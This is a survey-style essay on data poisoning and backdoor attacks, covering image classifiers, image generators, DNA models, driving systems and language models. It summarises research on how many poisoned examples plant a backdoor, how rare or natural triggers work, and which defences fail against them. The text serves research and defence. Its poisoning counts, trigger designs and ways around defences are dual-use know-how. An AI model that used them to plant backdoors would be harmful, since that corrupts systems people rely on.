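A rare example can strongly affect predictions on the few inputs that resemble it while barely changing average accuracy. An influence of 0.4 on one image in a test set of 10,000 changes the expected average accuracy by 0.004 of a percentage point, which is too small for a developer to notice.

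At most 1,015 of the 18,099 memorised CIFAR-100 images had a large influence on any test image, though a bigger test set would presumably reveal more. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, both of which are common in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the pairs had influences below 0.4, and these were mostly different photographs that looked very similar.

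### Later support and challenges

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a separate proof, based on information theory, that accurate learning on long-tailed data requires memorising one-of-a-kind examples. It cautions that it is unclear how closely such theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks need memorisation. They gave every training image an extra, random label and trained a small added layer to predict it from the network's final features. Random labels follow no pattern, so correct predictions mean the features identify individual images. On ImageNet, the added layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly.

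Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever its features made the random labels predictable. On the full ImageNet set, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that memorising is necessary. But the same penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 and did not help on smaller portions of ImageNet. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, the network could no longer recognise the classes with few training images. They suggest that memorising helps when there are too few examples to show what a class has in common, and hurts when there are plenty.

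The gain on ImageNet is weaker evidence against Feldman's claim than it looks, because the penalty moved some of the memorisation into earlier layers. Applying the penalty at every layer did not improve test accuracy. The experiments therefore narrow the claim but do not refute it for the tail, the part that matters for these attacks.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare data can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, a rare example could affect inputs that do not closely resemble it. A false label might then do wider damage, but this is a guess, since the paper is about the benefits of memorisation.

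### What the scores imply for poison

An attacker who relabels the only training image of its kind removes a correct label and adds a false one. The network will probably memorise the false label and may then misclassify a few similar inputs, while average accuracy will barely change. The measurements make this plausible but do not demonstrate it, because Feldman and Zhang compared training with and without an example, usually a correctly labelled one, and never added false labels. Experiments in which attackers choose hard examples to poison are a more direct test.

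The attacker would also need to know which training image affects which future input. Feldman and Zhang identified these pairs by training thousands of networks with full access to both datasets. Even then, an influence of 0.3 means that the training image raises the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points, so an attack based on one such image would often fail. The scores are also of little use for assessing a backdoor triggered by a sticker, because that kind of backdoor has to work on many ordinary images.

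"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" includes a side experiment relevant to repairing a poisoned model. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, then froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was trained on each subset, because the frozen layers had already learned from the labels of all the images. A developer who deletes a suspicious image and retrains only the last layer would therefore probably leave most of the image's effect in place.

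### How thinly web data cover a concept

Datasets collected from the web seem too large for a small attacker to affect. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, argued that what matters is the amount of data about a single concept. They studied image generators, which produce pictures from written prompts, and counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images. The shares they report for five words correspond roughly to these counts:

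| Word | Images with the word in the caption | Images with the word or a related one |
|---|---|---|
| night | 1.3 million | 10.1 million |
| dragon | 294,000 | 624,000 |
| fantasy | 240,000 | 282,000 |
| neon | 144,000 | 5.6 million |
| alien | 52,000 | 72,000 |

These small shares of the dataset still amount to many examples. The abstract describes a typical concept as having thousands of examples, which can only be true of words rarer than any in the table.

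In their simplest attack on "dog", Shan and colleagues paired pictures of cats with captions about dogs. They trained a generator from scratch on a million images, including an average of 2,260 clean images related to each of the 121 concepts they attacked. According to an automatic classifier, 77% of the pictures generated for the attacked concept failed to show it when the training data included 500 mislabelled images, and 92% failed with 1,000. Their refined method, which subtly alters genuine pictures of the concept, needed only about 100 images.

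In the models trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed rose in proportion to the number of clean images related to the concept. It averaged 2% of the clean images, or about 45 for a concept with 2,260.

Large public models such as Stable Diffusion XL had already learned from an average of 986,000 related images per concept. About 100 poisoned images were still enough, although 2% of 986,000 would be almost 20,000. This is probably because Shan and colleagues put the poison into a later update of 100,000 images, only about 100 of which would have captions mentioning a dog. The result is therefore better evidence about poisoned updates than about poison scattered through the original 600 million images.

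They also compared 15 concepts and found that the scarcer ones were easier to corrupt. Counts that included related words predicted this better than counts of the word alone. This fits the mixture formula.

These attacks had no hidden trigger. Anyone who asked the poisoned model for a dog was likely to get a cat, so ordinary use would quickly expose the damage. The numbers also come from image generators and may not carry over to classifiers.

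### Count or share?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model did not grow in proportion to its training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger string. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

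The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Clean captions often mention dogs, so a larger image dataset contains more clean examples of dogs. But if a trigger string almost never occurs in ordinary text, more text provides almost no evidence against the backdoor, as the mixture formula implies.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the data used to fine-tune an existing model, so that it would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, but the added examples were harmless requests. The number of harmful requests that the model was trained to refuse always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the clean data most directly opposed to the poison never outnumbered it. The experiment shows that unrelated data do not dilute a backdoor, a narrower result than the paper's title suggests.

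*Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a study of poisoned fine-tuning data, found that clean data can make a backdoor more precise. The study mixed poisoned examples that contained a trigger with up to 30,000 ordinary instructions that did not. The clean data removed the bad behaviour from prompts without the trigger but not from prompts with it. A model trained only on poisoned examples has no basis for linking the behaviour to the trigger, because the trigger is in every example. The clean examples supply the missing contrast.

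The most informative test of whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data comes from models trained on DNA. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) inserted short trigger sequences followed by a fixed, meaningless continuation. In one of their models, which reads DNA in blocks of six letters, two triggers worked, but a third never did, even when poison made up 2% of the training data.

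The failed trigger consisted of two blocks. The researchers had removed that exact pair from the clean data, but the second block alone was the third most common in the whole dataset, with about 31 million occurrences compared with roughly 27,000 poisoned ones. Replacing blocks one at a time showed that the model's prediction depended mainly on the second block, so the trigger was effectively common for this model. The same trigger worked in another model, which processes DNA one letter at a time. A trigger's rarity therefore depends on the features that the model uses.

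Rarity alone did not explain how much poison a trigger needed. In both models, among the triggers that worked, the one that occurred in no genome needed the most poison. In the model that reads blocks, it reached 80% success when poison made up about 0.80% of the training data, compared with 0.55% for a trigger based on a natural binding site. Koilakos and colleagues tested only three triggers, so they could not separate the effect of rarity from the effects of length and other differences.

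Results for language models are similarly mixed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found that about 50 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, with no obvious difference between a rare trigger word such as "xylophone" and a common one such as "make". With fewer than 100 poisoned examples, however, the common word made the model behave more erratically on prompts without the trigger.

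In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned a model's training text to make it issue a harmful command, then trained it extensively on clean data. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With a rare string as the trigger, reducing the poison from 0.1% of the training text to 0.0005% cut success from 20% of prompts to 1.4% in single runs. The smaller amount was 2,500 documents, ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. The number of poisoned documents needed may therefore be nearly constant only for simple behaviours, or only until later training weakens the backdoor.

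At the 0.1% rate, an ordinary kind of file path succeeded as a trigger on 92.7% of prompts, compared with an average of 10.5% for the rare string. The path was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in text attached to the request. Moving the string to a random place in the task raised its success only to 12.5%, so position alone does not explain the gap. But the string was still unrelated to the task, and Hu and colleagues did not test a rare trigger that was related to it.

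The overall damage from poisoning depends on the share of training text that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the training text at random and measured how well language models predicted clean text. The models' uncertainty rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share. An attacker who wants to degrade a whole model must therefore poison text in proportion to the size of the dataset, while one who wants a response to a single rare trigger may not have to.

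The evidence suggests that an attack using a rare feature needs enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the association, and enough relative to the number of clean examples that share the feature. If no clean examples have the feature, only the first requirement applies.

### Objects already in public datasets

Public datasets already contain many objects that could serve as natural triggers, so attackers may not need to create their own images. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images (a large collection whose labels list every object in a picture) for objects that often appear alongside many others, such as jeans, chairs, wheels and chain-link fences. An attacker can then poison the pictures that contain one of these objects by relabelling them, without editing the images.

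The experiments used sets of about ten classes in which 20% of the training images were poisoned. On the Open Images sets, the models gave the attacker's label to 68% of test images with the trigger object. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. This attack was weaker and more visible than the yellow square on stop signs.

Wenger and colleagues excluded hands and faces as too common, but their search still favoured common objects because each class needed at least 50 images to poison. The search is therefore evidence that natural triggers exist, but not that rare ones work better. They also chose clean images without the trigger object, so the poison did not compete with correctly labelled pictures of, say, a guitar next to jeans. An attacker who could relabel only some of the pictures in a public dataset would face that competition, and a rare object would then have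 an advantage that this experiment could not reveal.

### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these studies documents a real attack that used rare training examples to poison a classifier in public use. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, but they supplied the poisoned data themselves. They also state that they did not demonstrate a successful attack from start to finish, because they did not show that their backdoors survive realistic later training. Shan and colleagues also ran the poisoned updates of Stable Diffusion themselves.

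There is better evidence that outsiders could get poisoned content into training data. Koilakos and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that poisoning 0.01% of some web-scale datasets would have cost about $60. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Graf and colleagues, who found that poisoned content can enter realistic systems for collecting web text. Neither finding shows that anyone has used this access to target rare examples.

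A real case of poisoning could also be hard to recognise. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet and found 315 "natural backdoors", weaknesses that an attacker can exploit like planted ones. Finding a working trigger in a deployed classifier would therefore not prove that anyone had poisoned it. An investigator would also need evidence from the training data.

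## Experiments with rare attributes as triggers

The mixture formula predicts that natural features such as smiles, hats and green paint work better as triggers the rarer they are in clean data. Many researchers have planted backdoors with unusual natural features, but few have compared rare features with common ones while keeping everything else the same.

### Green cars, striped walls and Ed Wood

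Some of the earliest semantic triggers come from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. The researchers searched CIFAR-10 for cars with distinctive features and found 30 green cars, 21 with racing stripes and 12 in front of vertically striped walls. They set aside three images of each kind for testing, relabelled the rest as birds and gave them to a malicious participant in federated learning. After a single contribution from this participant, the shared model classified nearly all the test images as birds. However, each test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs, so it provides little evidence about other cars with the same feature.

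The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one. The researchers suggested that green cars look more like the other participants' images, so later training overwrites that backdoor sooner. They saw a similar pattern in a model that predicts the next word a person will type, where backdoors faded faster when the trigger was a common phrase, such as "like driving". Backdoors also faded faster when the word the attacker wanted the model to suggest was uncommon, such as "Jeep".

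An attacker who could only poison data would find this much harder. The malicious participant sent back an enlarged update, whereas poisoned data alone failed to plant a backdoor in one round. In repeated attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoning data alone required 20% of the participants to match what an attacker who could also manipulate updates achieved with 1%. The researchers also gave the attacker every image with the trigger feature, so no honest participant had a correctly labelled green car. They report that the attack still works when honest participants have similar images, but that the backdoor does not last as long.

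Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, used a name as the backdoor trigger in a film-review classifier. They altered the training code so that it inserted the name of Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films, into reviews and labelled them positive. The model then classified 98% of reviews containing the name as positive. Its overall accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 91.3%, because few test reviews mentioned Wood. They explain that a semantic trigger must appear in only a small share of inputs, since the model cannot give the same review both the correct label and the attacker's.

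### A broad smile on a young face

Han and colleagues generated their rare examples instead of searching for them. They attacked a forgery detector, which classifies a picture of a face as real or computer-generated. The attacker wants generated faces with the trigger to pass as real.

The researchers took 60,000 images from the DFFD dataset, half of them photographs and half of them faces made by the image generators PGGAN and StyleGAN. The researchers used four fifths of the images for training and the rest for testing.

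To find rare attributes, Han and colleagues first measured how broadly people in the dataset smiled. Existing tools could detect smiles but not measure their breadth well, so they outlined facial features with software and divided the area of the mouth by the area of the face. Most faces scored below 0.025, with a long, thin tail of higher scores. They also used an age-estimation program, which classified few faces as under 20.

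StyleGAN builds each face from a list of numbers. Shifting those numbers in one known direction broadens the smile, and shifting them in another makes the face look younger. Han and colleagues used these shifts to generate faces whose smile, apparent age, or both were at the rare end of the range, and they labelled these poisoned faces as real.

They also added the same generated faces without the shifts, correctly labelled as fake. When they left these out, the detector tended to classify all the attacker's faces as real, with or without the trigger. The poisoned faces presumably shared other features besides the smile, and nothing in the training data kept the detector from relying on those features. A matched pair differs only in the smile and apparent age, so the detector has to use those attributes to fit both labels. The clean examples in the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic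 Learning* had much the same effect on language models.

The main comparison used a poisoning rate of 2.78%, or roughly 1,300 to 1,400 images.

| Trigger | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Attacker's faces without the trigger classified as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 99.99% | 99.6% |
| White square in a corner (BadNets) | 99.8% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 98.4% | 99.89% | 98.1% |
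| Rough skin texture | 97.1% | 99.99% | 99.2% |
| Broad smile | 97.7% | 99.91% | 99.4% |
| Broad smile and youth | 99.3% | 99.84% | 99.7% |

Adding youth made more difference when the smile was milder, raising attack success from 86.3% to 95.1%. Han and colleagues explain that many ordinary generated faces also smile a little, so a mild smile alone does not distinguish the poisoned faces.

The benefit of the second attribute was less consistent in other settings. Adding youth raised the success rate from 95.9% to 99.0% with the Xception detector, but only from 99.2% to 99.3% with ResNet-34. When the attacker generated the faces with Stable Diffusion, adding youth to the smile raised the rate only from 96.5% to 96.6%, even though there was room for improvement.

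### Rarity or a larger change?

Han and colleagues argue that combining attributes makes a trigger rarer because, if the attributes are independent, the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose 5% of faces have a broad smile and 10% look under 20. If these attributes were independent, 0.5% of faces would have both. But if 30% of the young faces had broad smiles, 3% of all faces would have both, six times as many. A combination is never more common than its rarest attribute, even when the attributes are dependent, but multiplying their probabilities may greatly overstate how rare the combination is.

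A more serious problem is that the edits that make a face rarer also change it more. A very broad smile is rarer than a mild one, but it is also easier for a network to detect, and adding youth changes the face in a second way. Han and colleagues did not compare rare and common attributes using edits of equal size, which would have been a fairer test. Their rough-skin trigger succeeded 97.1% of the time, almost as often as the broad smile, although they chose it through trials on a stand-in detector and not for its rarity.

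The white square did slightly better than either natural trigger. An attacker would therefore have reason to prefer the smile only if it were harder to notice or more likely to survive defences.

Han and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot access the training data, but they chose the rare attributes by measuring the dataset they attacked. A real attacker might guess that broad smiles and young faces are uncommon, or measure how common they are in a similar public dataset. That seems plausible for faces, but they did not test how much a wrong guess would weaken the attack.

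Having only two classes may also have made the attack easier. Some clean faces with the rare attributes are real photographs and already have the label the attacker wants, so only the fake ones have labels that directly contradict the poisoned examples. If there were ten equally common classes and a rare attribute was spread evenly across them, about nine tenths of the clean images with that attribute would have contradictory labels.

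### Four defences and 22 inspectors

Han and colleagues tested their triggers against four kinds of defence. STRIP blends a suspicious image with clean ones and checks whether the model's prediction stays unusually constant. Artificial patterns often still force the same prediction after blending. With the natural triggers, predictions varied about as much as they did for clean images, so STRIP could not distinguish triggered images from clean ones well.

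Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would push images into each class. It flags a class that needs a much smaller change than the others. This test does not work with only two classes, so Han and colleagues instead divided the size of the change needed for "real" by the size needed for "fake". Their triggers had higher ratios than those of most other attacks, which suggests that their triggers are harder to find. But no threshold was set for the ratio, so this comparison does not show whether a defender would have caught them.

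Fine-Pruning removes neurons that respond weakly to clean images, because some of them may serve only the backdoor. The natural triggers still had high success rates after pruning.

The last defence alters each test image before the detector sees it. Rotating images by 10 degrees cut the white square's success from 99.8% to 11.0%, while the smile with youth still succeeded 98.7% of the time. However, the rotation moved the square almost out of the picture, which is a weakness of its position in the corner. In the Stable Diffusion experiments, the researchers tried a wider range of alterations:

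| Alteration | White square | Warping | Smile and youth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.1% | 96.6% |
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 3.4% | 19.2% | 93.1% |
| JPEG compression | 100% | 83.8% | 96.7% |
| Cropping to the centre | 0% | 98.1% | 96.5% |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 100% | 45.3% | 96.3% |

The square survived compression and resizing perfectly, and the warping survived cropping. Only the natural triggers survived all four alterations, which makes sense because a photo of a smiling person still shows the smile after it is rotated or compressed.

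All these defences examine the finished model or its inputs, and none checks the training data for false labels. The clean detector classified 99.6% of the attacker's unedited faces as fake. A developer who trained a similar detector on trusted images and ran it on new contributions might therefore find many generated faces labelled as real, unless the smile also caused that detector to misclassify them.

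In the inspection study, 22 people judged whether images looked poisoned. They flagged 61% of the images with the white square, 14% of those with the smile, 9% of those with the smile and youth, 7% of the warped images and 2% of the clean images. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/44, which suggests that each person saw two images of each kind. If so, the smile with youth and the warping differ by a single judgement. The study supports the claim that natural triggers are much less noticeable than a patch, but it is too small to rank the smile, the smile with youth and the warping against each other.

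### Sentence structures from common to rare

Experiments on text come closer to isolating rarity. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li et al., 2021) used sentence structure as a trigger for film-review classifiers. A paraphrasing program turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", and the attacker labelled the result as positive. The trigger here is the opening subordinate clause.

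They repeated the attack with six structures whose frequency in the 6,920 clean training sentences varied widely. Their main experiments with the same language model, BERT, used a poisoning rate of 20%.

| Share of clean sentences with the structure | 32.16% | 17.20% | 5.60% | 1.40% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 88.9% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 96.9% |
| Clean accuracy | 86.6% | 89.7% | 90.2% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.4% |

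Attack success rose at every step, but about two thirds of the gain came from the step between the two most common structures. Reducing the frequency from 1.40% to 0.01% added only 1.5 points. If r was 20% here too, the mixture formula implies that about 95% of the training sentences with the 1.40% structure were already poisoned, so making the structure rarer could not add much.

The formula fits the results for the most common structure less well. Poisoned sentences would have made up only about 44% of the training sentences with that structure, yet the attack succeeded 88.9% of the time. Almost a third of ordinary sentences also had that structure, but clean accuracy was less than four points lower than when the rarest structure was the trigger. The network probably used something besides structure, such as awkward phrasing left by the paraphrasing program. The six structures also differ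 in ways other than frequency, since some produce questions or fragments.

*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) later tested five structures on the same review dataset. All five succeeded between 97% and 100% of the time, leaving less room for rarity to affect the results. Qi and colleagues' rarest structure remains a standard test case, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses it to evaluate a new way of removing backdoors.

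Researchers disagree about how noticeable a rare structure is. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned sentences with 160 normal ones and asked three people to label each as written by a person or altered by a machine. On a scale where 100 means they found all the poisoned sentences with no false alarms, the majority verdicts scored 9.9 for rare structures and 72.5 for inserted rare words. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023) argues that such a structure would stand out to readers, but supports this with only a few example sentences.

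That paper makes a stronger point by counting sentence structures across the whole poisoned training set. A structure that normally appears in one sentence in 10,000 becomes one of the most common, and it nearly always has the same label. The set as a whole therefore looks plainly wrong, even though a single poisoned sentence may look normal. A developer who measured smiles could also notice a sudden surplus of broadly smiling young faces.

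The defence of deleting words that made a sentence less fluent cut the success rate of inserted trigger words by more than 40 points on average, but hardly affected the structural trigger. Rewriting every test sentence in the most common structure lowered the structural trigger's success rate from 98.2% to 62.0% with BERT. However, it also reduced clean accuracy by almost 12 points, so few developers would want to use it.

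### Unusual manoeuvres on the road

Self-driving cars use trajectory prediction to estimate where nearby vehicles will go. In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) altered recorded traffic scenes so that a particular manoeuvre by one car made the model predict a false path for another. The attacker they assume controls only the training data and later triggers the backdoor by performing the manoeuvre on the road.

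They clustered the recorded trajectories to find a rare pattern, in which a car slows down, speeds up and slows down again. They compared it with ordinary braking and with the mere presence of a car 25 metres ahead or behind. The table gives the average distance between the predicted path and the desired path at a poisoning rate of 30%. On triggered scenes, the desired path is the attacker's, so a short distance means the attack succeeded.

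| Trigger | Error on triggered scenes | Error on clean scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Car at a set position | about 3.4 m | 3.9 m |
| Braking | 4.1 m | 5.2 m |
| Slowing, speeding up, slowing | 2.9 m | 3.8 m |

A model trained on clean data had an error of 3.5 metres on clean scenes. Messaoud and colleagues concluded that triggers worked best when they relied on rare patterns. They suggested that triggers based on position alone did poorly because ordinary cars often occupy the same places without the attacker's outcome, and the mixture formula describes this competition.

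The comparison with braking is less clear because the rare pattern was identical every time, while the braking pattern depended on the car's initial speed. A network may find a fixed pattern easier to learn whether or not it is rare. The best results came from combining position with movement, or from having a second car copy another car's movements. With position and braking combined, a 5% poisoning rate was enough to change the model's predictions substantially.

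The researchers also used clustering for defence. They grouped the 9,041 validation scenes by the paths that cars took and estimated that a reviewer would need to check fewer than 200 scenes for a 99% chance of seeing a poisoned one. This estimate assumes that the reviewer would recognise a poisoned scene.

A rare combination can also be hard to learn. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, trained simulated cars to turn sharply left when two other vehicles performed a coordinated manoeuvre. When both vehicles passed the car at once, it never reached its destination on easy, medium or hard maps. When one vehicle braked while the other overtook, the failure rates were 90%, 73% and 56%. Clean cars failed on 0%, 23% and 18% of trips. Han and colleagues recommend adding attributes to make a trigger rarer, but each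 addition gives the model more to learn.

A car trained only on the poisoned examples also reacted to near misses, often turning left when just one vehicle passed. Chen and colleagues therefore added similar manoeuvres with the correct response, just as Han and colleagues added matched faces. In the comparisons they report, failures after near misses fell from 78–100% to 0–13%. Their attacker could see the whole dataset and alter the rewards used in training, but could not change the training algorithm. At r = 10%, the attack also used as many near misses as poisoned examples, so the poisoning rate covers only half of the data the attacker had to insert.

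### Triggers that need a second condition

An attacker can make a rare combination out of a common attribute and an artificial trigger. In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built backdoors that activate only when a white square appears together with an innocuous attribute, such as a smile in face recognition or rain in a traffic-sign image. They relabelled images with both as the target class. They also added correctly labelled images with the square but not the attribute, so that the square alone would not activate the backdoor.

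Half the inserted images had false labels and half had correct ones. Together they made up 12% of the training set for traffic signs and 15% for the other tasks.

| Task and attribute | Square and attribute | Square only | Attribute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, black paper | 99.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Traffic signs, rain | 98.9% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Faces, smile | 92.6% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
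| Faces, open mouth | 93.8% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Faces, glasses | 98.4% | 5.6% | 7.5% |

Success rates are the percentage of test images that the model assigned to the attacker's class. Making the backdoor depend on both conditions takes a fair amount of poisoned data. At a 1% poisoning rate on traffic signs, success fell to 72.4%, and the square alone activated the backdoor 21.5% of the time.

These results do not show that the attribute must be rare. Ma and colleagues chose attributes because they are widespread, and the square alone was already absent from the clean images. Requiring the attribute as well as the square helps hide the backdoor, because a developer who tested the square on unsmiling faces would usually see the correct answer. Many defences assume that a trigger works on every image in a class, and none of the eleven that the researchers tested reliably stopped this attack.

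Ma and colleagues also made an object detector miss people who wore a particular blue T-shirt in the rain. Neither the T-shirt nor rain looks suspicious, but they simulated the rain with software.

### Triggers in front of a camera

In Han and colleagues' attack, the attacker creates the fake face and can submit it as a digital file, so a camera never has to capture the trigger. Attackers of face recognition or self-driving cars, however, often need a trigger that works at different distances, at different angles and in different light. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven objects that people wore in front of face-recognition systems. Six had attack success rates above 90%, and only earrings failed. Success evidently depends on how well the model can detect the object as well as on how unusual the object is.

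Wenger and colleagues describe a similar result for lane detection, in which attackers poisoned training data with edited images and then activated the backdoor with real traffic cones. Such objects can also activate a backdoor by accident. To measure this, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) collected 9,790 photographs of volunteers with seven physical triggers and another 8,104 with ten other objects. The researchers took the photographs over two months, indoors and outdoors, in different weather.

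More recent attacks use triggers that look plausible in their surroundings. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image editor to put sunglasses on faces and a small blue cap symbol above road signs, though its malicious participants also control their own training. In *BadDreamer* (2026), the trigger is a yellow delivery rider. The attacker shows the rider in the first frames of a driving video but not the later ones, so that a model that predicts future video learns to expect a clear road. The researchers composited the rider into the clips, so the poisoned clips alone are not evidence of how a model would respond to a real rider on a street.

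*FIDA* (2026) also uses facial attributes as triggers, in this case changes in eyebrow shape or makeup. It argues that these should survive being photographed better than faint pixel patterns do. That is plausible for makeup, but a camera can blur a small change in eyebrow shape. Many people also have similar eyebrows, and the more a trigger resembles normal variation, the more often people will activate it by accident.

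Defenders have begun to look for natural triggers directly. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) uses a model trained on both images and text to look for triggers such as makeup in face images. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) tries to identify which accessory activates a backdoored network. The method included the true trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, among its top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. This success rate may not carry over to Han and colleagues' trigger, a certain degree of smile on a face of a certain age, because an accessory is easier to name and test.

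## Experiments on which classes and examples are poisoned

An attacker who has chosen a trigger must also choose which images to put it on and which class to target. Under the mixture formula, class size does not affect how well an artificial trigger works, so any effect must come from differences between real networks and the ideal learner. Two studies have looked for such an effect and reached different conclusions about whether imbalance helps the attacker.

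### Relabelling small classes as the largest

Lin and colleagues tested whether a model's bias towards the largest class helps an attacker. They made imbalanced versions of standard image datasets, added a patch to images from the nine smaller classes, and relabelled those images as the largest class. Their first experiment, on handwritten digits, used 45 poisoned images in each long-tailed set and 18 in each set with step imbalance. The attack succeeded more often as the imbalance ratio (IR) rose, and in the most extreme step version the 18 images produced a success rate above 95%. But raising the ratio meant shrinking nine of the ten classes, which made the whole dataset smaller, so the poisoning rate also rose, from less than 0.08% to about 0.4% in the long-tailed case.

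A second set of experiments fixed the rate at 0.3% instead. The first two rows of the table follow from class sizes of about 6,000 images before shrinking. The size of a trigger is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

| Step imbalance, IR | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 180 | 99 | 34 | 19 | 18 |
| Share of small-class images poisoned | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
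| Attack success, trigger size 0.8 | 14.3% | 14.8% | 15.4% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| Attack success, trigger size 4 | 39.2% | 47.9% | 49.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Attack success, trigger size 8 | 90.5% | 90.3% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

At an IR of 200, the attacker had a tenth as many poisoned images as in the balanced set and still did better with every trigger. Nine kinds of attack with very faint triggers also did better at an IR of 200, by 6 to 23 percentage points over the balanced set. A likely reason is that a network trained on only 30 examples of a digit (second row) has learned little about it, so a trigger has less to override.

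Part of the gain may come from ordinary classification errors rather than the trigger. A network trained on 6,000 zeros and 30 sevens will misclassify some sevens as zeros even without a trigger, and each of these errors counts as a success if the seven has a patch on it. Lin and colleagues do not subtract these errors. The success rate of the faintest trigger is a rough upper limit on how often they occur, since that trigger can hardly make a seven less likely to be classified as a zero. This limit is 23% at an IR of 100 and 36% at 200, so these errors cannot explain the rise from 39% to 100% for the trigger of size 4.

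The experiments also don't separate the effect of having less data overall from the effect of one class being larger than the rest. The balanced set has 60,000 images and the most imbalanced one about 6,300. A balanced set of 6,300 images would have shown how much each contributes.

The effect also disappears when the attack is already easy. On CIFAR-10, with a clearly visible patch and the same rate of 0.3%, success was between 99.7% and 100% at every IR. Differences appeared only when the researchers added heavy random noise to the triggered images, which reduced success to 68% for the balanced set and 93% for an IR of 200. The backdoor may have been more robust to noise at the higher IR, or the network may have assigned unrecognisable images to its largest class.

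The attack also doesn't depend on a large target class. Lin and colleagues aimed it at the smallest class of CIFAR-10, at the same poisoning rate and with IRs up to 200, and it still succeeded more than 90% of the time. At an IR of 200, that class would contain 25 genuine images and about 15 poisoned ones.

### Drawing poison at random from a long-tailed set

Pang and colleagues argue that imbalance makes backdoors harder to plant. In their experiments, the attacker picks images at random from the whole training set and relabels them all as one target class. On the long-tailed CIFAR-10 described earlier (IR of 100), a 10% poisoning rate gives about 1,240 poisoned images, with around 500 from the largest class and only 5 from the smallest.

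If the smallest class is the target, poisoned images outnumber its 50 clean ones by about 25 to 1, so the network learns the target class mostly from images of other things. If the target is a larger class, the clean and poisoned images under its label are closer in number, and the network has to fit two very different kinds of image to one label. In both cases, Pang and colleagues expect either the attack or clean accuracy to suffer.

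Their third obstacle is data augmentation, which means cropping, rotating or otherwise distorting training images to make the data more varied. Developers use it heavily on small classes, and strong distortion can spoil a faint trigger.

Their method adjusts the distortion during training. It distorts clean images of a class more strongly when the network does well on that class and less strongly when it does badly. For poisoned images, it favours distortions that leave the picture easy to classify. A trigger generator then adds a different faint pattern to each image. The attacker must control training, so this is not a data-only attack.

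Pang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with an IR of 50 and on CIFAR-100 with an IR of 10. They compared it with two other dirty-label attacks: WaNet, which warps images, and IAB, which generates a separate trigger for each image. The method's average success rate over target classes of all sizes was 97.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.9% for WaNet and 93.3% for IAB. On CIFAR-100, it was 98.6%, compared with 98.0% for IAB.

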